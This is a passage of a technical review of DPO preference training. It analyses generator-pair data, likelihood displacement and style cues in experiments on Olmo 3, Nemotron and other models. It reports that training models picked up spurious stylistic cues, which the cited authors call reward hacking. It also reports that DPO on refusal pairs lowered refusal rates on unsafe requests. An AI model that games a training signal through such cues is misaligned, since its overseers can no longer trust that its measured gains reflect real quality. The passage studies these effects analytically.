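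The gap between the two generators also loosely matches the pattern of gains. They differ most on the two programming and two AIME benchmarks, by 55 to 76 points, and DPO improved all four. They differ least on IFEval, by 25 points, where DPO did the most harm. BIG-Bench Hard fits the pattern less well, since its score fell slightly despite a 49-point gap. Even a 25-point advantage for the chosen generator did not guarantee an improvement in the same skill.

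The benefit lasted through the next stage of training. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the 7B model averaged 74.1 with prior DPO and 71.9 without it. The version without DPO was ahead on only two of the ten benchmarks, by half a point or less. Each score comes from a single evaluation run.

The team also reports that DPO increased the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. This suggests that DPO did more than make the model's existing good answers more frequent. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a few of them can noticeably change the result.

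### Combining generator pairs with judged pairs

Olmo 3 Instruct answers without writing out its working. More models could supply answers for it, so the team also tried judged data, with GPT-4.1 scoring the candidates. These are the results for different preference data on a 7B development model:

| Preference data | Average of 9 | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | IFEval | LC-AE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
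| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Data from the earlier OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Judged, with newer models and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| + weak models always in the pool | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| + lowest-scoring response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

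Responses written by newer and better models brought no overall improvement on the old data. The team suspects that the new responses were all so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. LC-AE2 did rise by 12.3 points, but six of the other eight scores fell. This fits Pan and colleagues' results, in which better chosen responses also helped LC-AE2 far more than other benchmarks.

Switching to the lowest-scoring rejected response is the cleanest test of the gap, because it should make the rejected responses worse without changing the chosen ones. The average rose by 1.1 points and all nine benchmarks improved, most by a point or less. In the notation of the first section, $b$ is positive but modest here.

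Training on both kinds of data gave an average 2.8 points higher than training on the Qwen3 pairs alone. About 70% of this gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, and without that benchmark the gain is only 1.0 point. The team considers the two sources complementary, and the table supports this for IFEval, where adding the judged pairs recovered most of the loss caused by the Qwen3 pairs.

The final Instruct data has about 260,000 pairs, including 10,000 in which the responses differ only in the last turn of a conversation. To discourage long-winded answers, the team limited the length difference between responses to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. This limit somewhat reduced performance on mathematics after DPO but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. With the Qwen3 pairs, scores on LC-AE2 and ZebraLogic stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores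 kept rising for longer, so the team tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) documents an earlier use of the same generator pair. SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning. For answers with reasoning, its developers used Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. For direct answers, they used the Tülu 3 preference data. They trained with Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO that they found more stable.

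SmolLM3's chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B, a model it had already imitated through part of its SFT data. Hugging Face reports gains in mathematics, science, programming, chat, instruction-following and multilingual tasks. Performance on very long inputs fell, which the developers traced mainly to an earlier training stage. They repaired this by averaging the model's weights (90%) with those of an earlier checkpoint (10%). They published no comparison with SFT on the chosen responses, so it is unclear how much the contrast contributed to the gains.

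### Weak and strong traces for Nemotron-8B

In *Decomposing the Delta*, a team at Capital One compared strong and weak sources of traces for training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia. The training prompts were 16,500 mathematics problems. In the strong data, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both responses, and the chosen one had a correct answer while the rejected one did not. In the weak data, the chosen response came from s1-7B and the rejected one from s1-3B, two smaller reasoning models, and the team did not check the answers.

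One epoch of SFT on the s1-7B responses made Nemotron-8B worse at mathematics, while SFT on the chosen DeepSeek-R1 responses improved it. DPO improved it by similar amounts with either dataset. The s1-7B data fits Geng and colleagues' definition of weak data much better than the Olmo 3 data does. Nemotron-8B scores 61.0% on AIME 2024 and s1-7B scores 18.5%, and s1-7B is ahead only on GSM8K among the mathematics benchmarks.

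The similar DPO results do not prove that chosen quality is irrelevant, because the two datasets also differ in their contrast. One pairs right and wrong answers from a single model, while the other pairs answers from two models of different ability. DeepSeek-R1's better chosen responses could have made up for a less useful contrast. The team also selected the best-performing DPO checkpoint before training converged, which may have favoured DPO over the single epoch of SFT.

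The SFT results suggest that a model can still learn from a teacher it has imitated before. Nvidia's post-training data for the Nemotron family includes DeepSeek-R1 traces, so Nemotron-8B had probably seen many of them, yet SFT on more R1 traces helped. The new traces had all passed a correctness check, whereas the s1-7B traces and Olmo 3's Qwen3-32B traces had not. As with rejection sampling, the check may have caused some of the improvement.

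### Making the chosen generator stronger

The team then kept s1-3B as the source of every rejected response and tried six models as the source of the chosen ones. Another model, GPT-OSS-120b, rated the traces from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including step coherence, meaning that each step follows from the one before. The table gives the average gap in that rating beside each chosen model's own benchmark scores:

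| Chosen responses from | Gap in step coherence | Own AIME 2024 score | Own GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 0.96 | 18.5 | 28.3 |
| s1-14B | 1.60 | 34.8 | 48.9 |
| Nemotron-4B | 1.77 | 56.5 | 31.0 |
| Nemotron-8B | 2.01 | 61.0 | 46.6 |
| s1-32B | 2.00 | 55.0 | 50.9 |
| Nemotron-49B | 2.08 | 60.4 | 62.3 |

All the training problems were in mathematics, but stronger chosen models barely changed the trained model's results in that subject. Results in science and programming improved more clearly. The team suggests that Nemotron-8B was already so good at mathematics that it had little room to improve, and attributes the gains in other subjects to the wider gap.

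The experiment can't support that attribution. It holds the rejected responses constant, so chosen quality and the gap rise together, as in the first of the three designs in the opening section. Better chosen responses alone could account for the gains in science and programming.

The gap in ratings can also explain little of the differences among the strongest models. Between Nemotron-8B and Nemotron-49B, the gap in step coherence grows by only 0.07 points, while the chosen model's own GPQA score rises by almost 16. The programming result also warrants some caution, because Nemotron-8B starts at only 12.1% on LiveCodeBench. A score that low may partly reflect badly formatted or unfinished answers, which DPO could correct without making the model better at programming.

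### Training on the pairs with the widest gaps

The team used the same ratings to choose individual pairs from the responses of s1-32B and s1-3B. It took the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in each quality and trained a separate model on each selection.

The best set of 1,000 pairs raised the average score on four hard mathematics benchmarks by 2.3 points. Training on all 16,500 pairs raised it by 3.6 points, to about 60%, so 6% of the data gave nearly two thirds of the gain. With 5,000 pairs, every selection scored within 0.65 points of the full dataset. Selecting pairs by step coherence worked most consistently.

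The selections overlap, so it is hard to tell what step coherence adds. Of the top 1,000 pairs selected for step coherence, 87% were also selected for strategy coherence, which rates the overall plan. The team also compared the selections with the full dataset but not with random sets of the same size. A random 5,000 pairs might have done as well, since Geng and colleagues and the Olmo team both found that more pairs do not always help.

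Selecting pairs with a wide rating gap also selects for good chosen responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, a pair with a gap of 4 must have a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 1. The results therefore show that a small, carefully selected set can be enough, but they don't show that the gap is the reason.

### Preferring wrong answers to right ones

To test whether the models learn mainly from correct final answers, the team had Nemotron-4B write both responses to each of 3,500 problems, then trained Nemotron-8B on each combination of right and wrong answers. The mathematics score is an average over seven benchmarks, and the science score covers advanced questions across many subjects.

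| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Right | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 71.9 | 57.09 |
| Wrong | Right | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.63 |

Nemotron-8B started at about 71.1 in mathematics, and all four datasets raised that score, even the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. In science, its scores on the two benchmarks average 56.65, so that preference made no difference there. *Decomposing the Delta* concludes that much of the training signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in whether the final answer is correct.

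A difference in reasoning quality can't easily explain why the model improved both on pairs that prefer right answers to wrong ones and on pairs that prefer the reverse. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses exactly reverses the first DPO update. If right answers also tend to have more coherent working, the reversed pairs teach the model to prefer less coherent working.

Preferring right answers to wrong ones raised the mathematics score by 1.9 points, and preferring wrong answers to right ones raised it by at least 0.8. The average of the two gains, at least 1.35 points, is the part that doesn't depend on the order of the pairs. Half the difference between them, at most 0.55 points, is the part that does. At least 70% of the 1.9-point gain therefore came from something other than the direction of the contrast.

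Some of the shared gain may be a measurement artefact. All four gains are measured from the same starting score, so if that score were slightly low by chance, every dataset would seem to help. Random sampling of answers probably adds about half a point of noise to an average of these seven benchmarks. If the team selected checkpoints by their scores on the same benchmarks, that would also raise the results. The best of five equally good checkpoints would score about 0.6 points too high on average, which is most of the smallest gain in the table.

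DPO may also have effects that do not depend on which response is chosen. It can make both responses less likely or make a model's answers less varied, and either change might help a model that samples its answers at random. The differences between two wrong answers to the same problem can still be useful, but only if the chosen answer is usually better. If the team ordered the wrong-wrong pairs at random, those pairs contained no consistent contrast, and the 0.8-point gain from training on them is another sign of a general effect or of noise.

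These results are evidence against contrast as the main cause of the mathematics gains in this experiment. They are weaker evidence against it in other experiments, because both responses came from the same model and the gains were small. For Geng and colleagues' reversed pairs, made from the trained model's own answers and a smaller model's, the same calculation gives 0.55 points for the direction of the contrast and −0.15 for everything else.

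Neither the Olmo 3 comparison nor the one between s1-7B and s1-3B included reversed or randomly ordered pairs, so some of DPO's advantage over SFT could come from effects unrelated to which response was better. For Olmo 3, the PopQA result and the gain from worse rejected responses in the Instruct data make it less likely that such effects explain all of the advantage, but a run with shuffled labels would test this directly.

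## When DPO makes the chosen response less likely

DPO often makes the chosen responses less likely than they were before training, an effect called likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works that report it. SFT, by contrast, makes the chosen responses more likely. Likelihood displacement is relevant to whether DPO is a form of imitation, because a model that has become less likely to write the chosen responses has not simply learned to copy them.

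### A loss that sees only the difference

Suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response from −50 to −55 and that of the rejected response from −60 to −90. The shifts are $s_w=-5$ and $s_l=-30$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1\times 25=2.5$. The DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.079. It would drop by the same amount if the chosen response's log-probability rose by 25 and the rejected response's stayed the same. The SFT loss on the chosen response, however, rises from 50 to 55.

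The model may still have learned from the chosen response, because displacement rules out little besides literal copying. A fall of 5 in log-probability makes that exact text about 150 times less likely, but the model could be writing the same solution in other words. The text's probability might also have fallen further if DPO had not been pushing it up.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of DPO's push towards chosen responses and its push against rejected ones. The researchers collected a model's answers after DPO and measured how much each push had moved the model towards those answers during training. For prompts like those in the training data, the push towards chosen responses accounted for most of the movement, and the push against rejected ones had no clear effect. For unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the push against rejected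 responses helped to shape the answers late in training. On familiar prompts, the model may therefore learn its answers largely by imitating the chosen responses, even if those responses become less likely.

### Why the rejected response can dominate

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the loss is lopsided. Its derivatives with respect to the two probabilities are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w)}=-\frac{\beta k}{\pi_\theta(y_w)},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l)}=\frac{\beta k}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

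In one example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response 0.1, so the loss is four times as sensitive to changes in the rejected response's probability. As that probability approaches zero, the sensitivity of the log-ratio grows without limit. Driving the rejected response's probability to zero minimises the loss whatever happens to the chosen response's probability, which cannot exceed 1.

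This argument is the reverse of the one Morimura and colleagues make for the chosen response, and it has the same weakness. In log-probability, the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one have equal weight. The probability limit of 1 also matters little for a paragraph whose log-probability starts at −120, which can still rise a long way.

The way training affects individual tokens explains the imbalance better. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. If a token has probability $p$, a small increase in its logit raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times as much. That factor is 0.05 for a chosen token at 95% and 0.95 for a rejected token at 5%. As training succeeds, the upward push on chosen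 tokens fades, while the downward push on rejected tokens stays strong until the weight $k$ shrinks.

The downward push also raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. For example, suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the last is pushed down. One gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. The two middle tokens lose probability even though only the last token was pushed down directly.

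Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic HH, where the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely while probability concentrates on outputs in which the model was already confident. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to lowering the probability of rejected responses, which makes errors grow fastest where the loss has the highest curvature. The shift in probability is a problem only if the outputs the model already favoured are worse than the chosen responses.

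### Why similar pairs are the most exposed

Squeezing can't explain every case. At the first token where two responses diverge, DPO pushes the chosen token's logit up and the rejected token's logit down in the same context, and the effects on all other logits cancel. If the model could adjust each logit freely, the chosen token would always become more likely. Kim and colleagues' single-step analysis implies that a response that always wins would also become more likely, but in a real model an update to one response also affects others.

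*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains how DPO can make the chosen response less likely. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token also has its own vector, and its logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w-W_l$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of every other token whose vector points in that direction.

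An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that "Never", "No" and "Yes" differ along one axis, from negative to affirmative, and that "Never" and "No" are otherwise identical. Training prefers "No" to "Never":

| Token | Position on the axis | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| No | −1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

"No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has improved. But the step was towards the affirmative end, and "Yes" lies further in that direction than "No". (The example leaves out changes to the tokens' own lists, which favour the chosen token.) DPO extrapolated similarly when Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three bold headers to two and it produced 81. Extrapolating past the chosen response can itself make that response less likely.

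Razin and colleagues tested this by training three models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" gained sharply. These figures give the largest fall between any two training steps, but after all 100 steps the chosen word was more likely than at the start in at least four of the six combinations of model and word pair. The harmful shift toward "Yes" in the OLMo runs was also short-lived. "Yes" had gained 0.40 after five steps, but after 25 steps the biggest gains went to variants of "no" with different capitals or spacing.

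*ACPO* (2026), a study of models that work with images, blurs the same distinction. Under DPO, the chosen responses' implicit reward ($\beta$ times the log-ratio) rises and then declines to about +2, while the rejected responses' reward falls to −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement, but a positive reward means that the chosen responses have only fallen from a peak and are still more likely than under the reference model.

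For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with what they call the CHES score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five levels of this score. Chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, though they became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

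The CHES score depends on response length as well as similarity. Nearly all hidden embeddings in these models have positive inner products with each other, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. Pairs with high scores often had rejected responses that were longer than the chosen ones. Razin and colleagues normalised the score for length before using it to filter data.

### Harmful and harmless displacement

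Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Their main example of catastrophic displacement comes from safety training. They had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct write two answers to each of several hundred unsafe requests, and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked which one to use as the chosen response.

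DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training was meant only to teach the models to refuse. The table compares this run with three alternatives. The changes in log-probability are averages over the training data.

| Training | Chosen log-prob., Gemma | Chosen log-prob., Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
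| DPO plus an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, one refusal and one compliant answer per pair | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO, only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

In the last row, the chosen refusals still lost a great deal of probability, yet the models refused more often, so the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. The filter mostly keeps pairs that contrast a refusal with compliance. These pairs push the model away from complying, whereas pairs of two refusals do not.

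Filtering also shortened the training. The full set has about 370 pairs, so the 5% kept is about 18, fewer than one batch of 32. If Razin and colleagues ran one epoch here too, each filtered run took a single step. Less training could explain why the filtered runs did less damage, but not why refusals rose.

Displacement could also hurt in mathematics, because few responses to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found that DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. The gains of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 show that this drop can be avoided.

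A model can also get worse when the likelihood of its chosen responses barely changes. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using DPO with an SFT term. The average log-probability per token changed by less than 0.1 for chosen responses and fell by 14.2 for rejected ones. The fall for rejected responses accounted for over 96% of the growth in the gap between the two. Accuracy at extracting facts from filings hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by an average of 30 points over eight runs.

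None of Yuan's preference pairs covered the sorting task, which calls for a bare label, and most of them preferred long analytical answers. Yuan ran no version without the SFT term, so either that term or the DPO term could have caused the damage. The size of the suppression is also uncertain, because it was less than half as large when Yuan measured it on the base model without the compression used in training. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be damaged while its chosen log-probability holds steady, and Razin and colleagues' filtered runs show that this log-probability can fall without harm.

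### Losses that protect the chosen response

If DPO's main problem is too little imitation of the chosen response, changing the loss to keep that response likely should fix it. Cho and colleagues compared three such changes, applying each to a model that had already been through SFT on the chosen responses. They trained on UltraFeedback to test on IFEval, and on a set of reasoning problems to test on GSM8K.

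| Training | Change to the DPO loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 23.03 | – | – |
| DPO | None | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO + SFT | Add $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | Subtract $\lambda\beta\max(0,-s_w)$ inside $\sigma$ | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | Replace $\pi_\theta(y_l)$ with $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$ | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

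On the small model, plain DPO scores 2.2 points higher than SFT on IFEval, and the best protection adds another 1.9 points. Each configuration was run only once, and sampling error alone is close to two points on IFEval and a little over one on GSM8K. Bounded DPO has the highest score in every column. The SFT term and DPO-Positive each score slightly below plain DPO in one column, so more imitation did not reliably help.

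The three losses differ greatly in how much they protect the chosen response. At the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the SFT term makes the initial push towards the chosen response 21 times as strong as the push against the rejected one. Cho and colleagues found that, in a long training run on a small dataset, the SFT term drove the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference.

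DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its starting value. In the example with shifts of −5 and −30, a penalty weight of $\lambda=5$ subtracts 2.5 inside $\sigma$, so the shifts no longer reduce the loss from its starting value of 0.693.

Bounded DPO limits how much the model can lower its loss by suppressing the rejected response. Cho and colleagues set $\lambda=0.5$, so even a rejected probability of zero counts as a fall of only 0.69 in log-probability. Once the rejected response's log-probability has actually fallen by 5, the push against it is less than 1% as strong as the push towards the chosen response. If the loss on a pair never rises, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability. Training thus starts by contrasting the two responses but soon becomes almost entirely imitation of the chosen one. Bounded DPO's good results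 suggest that most of plain DPO's suppression of rejected responses was unnecessary on this data, though the differences are too small to confirm this.

### When lowering the chosen response helps

Protecting the chosen response makes sense only if it is worth imitating. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, therefore proposed one loss for chosen responses that are better than the model's own and another for those that are worse:

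$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}}=-\sigma(\beta s_w)+\sigma(\beta s_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}}=\sigma(\beta s_w)-\sigma\big(\beta(s_w-s_l)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. At the start of training, the two terms of APO-down cancel for the chosen response, so the first step only pushes down the likelihood of the rejected response and doesn't train the model to imitate the chosen one.

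They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on four datasets with the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure below is the change in accuracy, averaged over 18 checkpoints and two versions of the benchmark.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | SFT | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's, usually a weaker one | Another model's | −0.6 | +1.1 | −0.4 | **+2.1** |
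| The better of the model's own two answers | The worse one | +0.8 | +1.6 | +1.1 | **+2.3** |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the model's answer | The model's answer | 0.0 | +0.5 | **+3.7** | −4.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | The model's answer | **+1.6** | −5.7 | −7.4 | −6.2 |

When the chosen responses were mostly weaker than the model's own, APO-down, the loss designed to lower their probability, did best, and SFT made the model slightly worse. The model improved from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, without any lasting imitation of the chosen ones. When the chosen responses were GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, the ranking reversed, with APO-zero far ahead of DPO and APO-down seriously damaging the model. Whether training needs to include imitation depends on whether the chosen responses are better than what the model would write.

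Good chosen responses can still contrast poorly with the rejected ones, as GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised answers show. SFT on these answers improved the model, but every loss that also used the rejected responses made it worse. A revision keeps most of the original answer, so the two responses differ mainly where GPT-4 Turbo improved something. Two separately written answers also differ in style and structure, and the losses amplify those differences too. He et al. saw a similar failure when they took every chosen response from other models and every rejected one from the model being trained.

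These are single runs, and in most of them accuracy varied by a point or more between checkpoints. For the model's own answers, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero because its best checkpoint scored higher, although APO-down had the higher average. With the weaker chosen responses, plain DPO did slightly better than APO-down on LC-AE2 (+2.9 against +2.4). The SFT figures for the model's own answers and for the revisions are identical on one version of the benchmark, which may be a copying error.

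A real dataset contains some chosen responses that are better than the model's own and some that aren't. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to pick the loss for each pair, but leave this to future work. Filtered DPO already compares the chosen response with the model's own, and deletes the pair if the model's is better. APO-down could instead keep that pair and train on the contrast, while lowering the probability of both responses.

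## What a fixed pair of generators teaches besides quality

The two models in a generator pair differ in habits, such as answer length and formatting, as well as in quality. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues argue that differences in these habits can overwhelm the training signal about quality. Two other studies found unintended behaviour in Olmo 3 models after DPO, and both used SFT on the chosen responses as a control.

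### Judged data against generator pairs

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced every response with one from a generator pair, always labeling the larger model's response as chosen. They tried five pairs: Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, OLMo 2 7B over 1B, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, and Gemma 2 27B over 9B.

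Each of the seven models was trained for 1,000 steps, with 128 pairs per step. The table gives the percentage-point change in average score across four benchmarks for OLMo 2 1B and seven benchmarks for the other models. The last column comes from a later experiment with nine generators.

| Trained model | Score before | Judged data | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of five pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
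|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | 38.8 | +4.80 | +0.46 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.2 | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.4 | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 36.0 | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.5 | +1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9 | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Aya 23 8B | 37.5 | +1.77 | +0.76 | – | – |

The judged data improved every model and beat the average generator pair on each one. Only Mistral 7B, which hardly gained from any dataset, did slightly better with two of the pairs than with the judged data. Many of the individual differences are small relative to sampling error, which is close to a point on a seven-benchmark average, but the pattern across models is convincing.

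Much of the judged data's lead comes from IFEval. In the four models with seven benchmarks and all five pairs, judged data raised IFEval by 3.1 to 13.7 points, while the five pairs changed it by an average of −0.1 to +2.7. On the other six benchmarks, the judged data led by 1.9 points for the two smallest of these models, 0.6 for Qwen1.5 4B and 0.1 for Mistral 7B. A judge can pick whichever response follows the instruction, whereas the size rule picks the larger model's response even when that response ignores the instruction. This could explain part of the difference even if style played no role.

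### How a habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues explain the poor results with a short piece of probability. Suppose that the stronger generator uses some stylistic feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p$ of its responses, and the weaker one uses it in a share $q$. Someone who sees only this feature guesses that the response with it is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it. If the two models write independently, the guesses are right with probability

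$$p(1-q)+\tfrac12\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p-q)$$

If the weaker model uses the feature more, one guesses the other way, so the general formula is $\frac12+\frac12|p-q|$.

Suppose a feature unrelated to quality appears in a chosen response with probability $p=0.8$ and in a rejected response with probability $q=0.3$, independently. Only the chosen response has the feature in 56% of pairs, only the rejected response has it in 6%, and the remaining 38% are ties. A rule that picks the response with the feature, and guesses at random on ties, is right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs. A larger dataset doesn't change this accuracy, because every new pair comes from the same two models.

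Averaging over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the stronger model uses bullet points more often in mathematics (0.8 against 0.3) and less often in programming (0.3 against 0.8), bullet points don't help distinguish the two models overall. But a language model can tell mathematics problems from programming problems, so it can still use bullet points to identify the stronger model's response with 75% accuracy in each subject.

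With these frequencies, the odds that a chosen response has the feature are 9.3 times the odds for a rejected one. Under Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum, a model that used the feature half the time before training would use it 90% of the time at $\beta=1$, more often than the stronger generator does. This assumes that the feature is unrelated to everything else in the responses.

Related theory suggests that DPO learns such features early. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which preferences depend on a weighted sum of relevant and spurious features, and notes that DPO can lower its loss through either kind. According to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), Moya and colleagues (2026) showed that the first gradient step already picks up any average difference in a spurious feature. For a binary feature, this difference is $p-q$, which also determines the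 accuracy of the guesses. Their remedy is to add randomly labelled pairs that have the same content but differ in style.

Learning a harmless habit probably lowers benchmark scores by reducing the weight $k$ in the DPO gradient, since the habit need not lower them by itself. If style alone raises $\beta(s_w-s_l)$ from 0 to 2, the weight on a pair falls from 0.50 to 0.12, and the model can then learn little about correctness from that pair.

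### Evidence that the trained models learned style

Length was an easy cue in three of the five generator pairs. The chosen response was longer in 81–82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% of the judged data. It was longer in only 44% and 48% of pairs in the two OLMo 2 datasets, yet these did no better than the others on OLMo 2 1B, so length can't be the whole explanation.

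Curci and colleagues therefore tested other features on mathematics problems from GSM8K. They described each response by 11 features, none of which measured length or content, including bold text, numbered lists, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols. They trained a logistic regression model on these features to tell chosen from rejected responses.

It gave a random chosen response a higher score than a random rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair, and 100% of the time for another pair picked as an extreme case. Several weak cues can evidently add up to a strong one. But the paper reports no such figure for the judged data, so it is unclear how much easier the generator pairs were to separate. GSM8K is also poorly suited to explaining results that differ most on IFEval.

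The training curves are a more direct sign. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model has shifted towards the chosen response more than towards the rejected one. It differed by about 27% between the two kinds of data, and generator pairs gave the higher accuracy and wider margins. The models learned to tell the responses apart very well but didn't improve much on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking.

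They argue that both datasets have the same underlying quality gap, so the extra accuracy must come from spurious signals. The datasets share prompts, but their responses come from different models, so the quality gaps may differ. A judge's errors would also lower accuracy on the judged data. The weak benchmark results make the style explanation plausible, but the curves alone do not prove it.

### Adding generators without a judge

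If the habits of two models cause the problem, mixing in more models should reduce it. In a varied pool, a model that often uses bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. Curci and colleagues show that a feature loses all its power to predict the label if selection depends only on quality and the feature is unrelated to quality. But if better models tend to write longer answers, length still predicts the label no matter how large the pool is.

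To test this without a judge, they sorted nine generators into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a programming benchmark. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, drew one model from each, and used the higher-tier model's response as the chosen one. This beat the average generator pair for three of the four trained models, though it stayed well below the judged data. On IFEval, it recovered 67–73% of the judged data's gain for all four models. On the other six benchmarks, it beat the average pair for two models and fell short of it for the other two.

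The gap between the stronger and weaker models changed along with diversity. On the three ranking benchmarks, the higher-tier model averaged about 30 points more than the lower-tier one, whereas Gemma 2 27B beats Gemma 2 9B by only 6. The ranking used IFEval, the benchmark with the largest gains, so wider gaps in the relevant skill might explain the improvement.

A smaller experiment pooled only the generators from the original five pairs. The four trained models gained 0.79, 1.21, 0.11 and 0.49 points, compared with 0.55, 0.82, 0.15 and 0.14 for the average pair. These differences are well within the noise. The experiment was not a strong test of the theory, because no generator supplied both chosen and rejected responses, so a generator's style could still reveal the label.

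### Why other teams saw gains

These results seem to conflict with the large gains that Geng and colleagues and the Olmo team reported, but the settings differ in several ways.

Six of the seven models here were finished chat or instruction models. Geng and colleagues also saw little gain from weak pairs in finished Llama 3 models. They got their large gain with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had not yet been preference-tuned.

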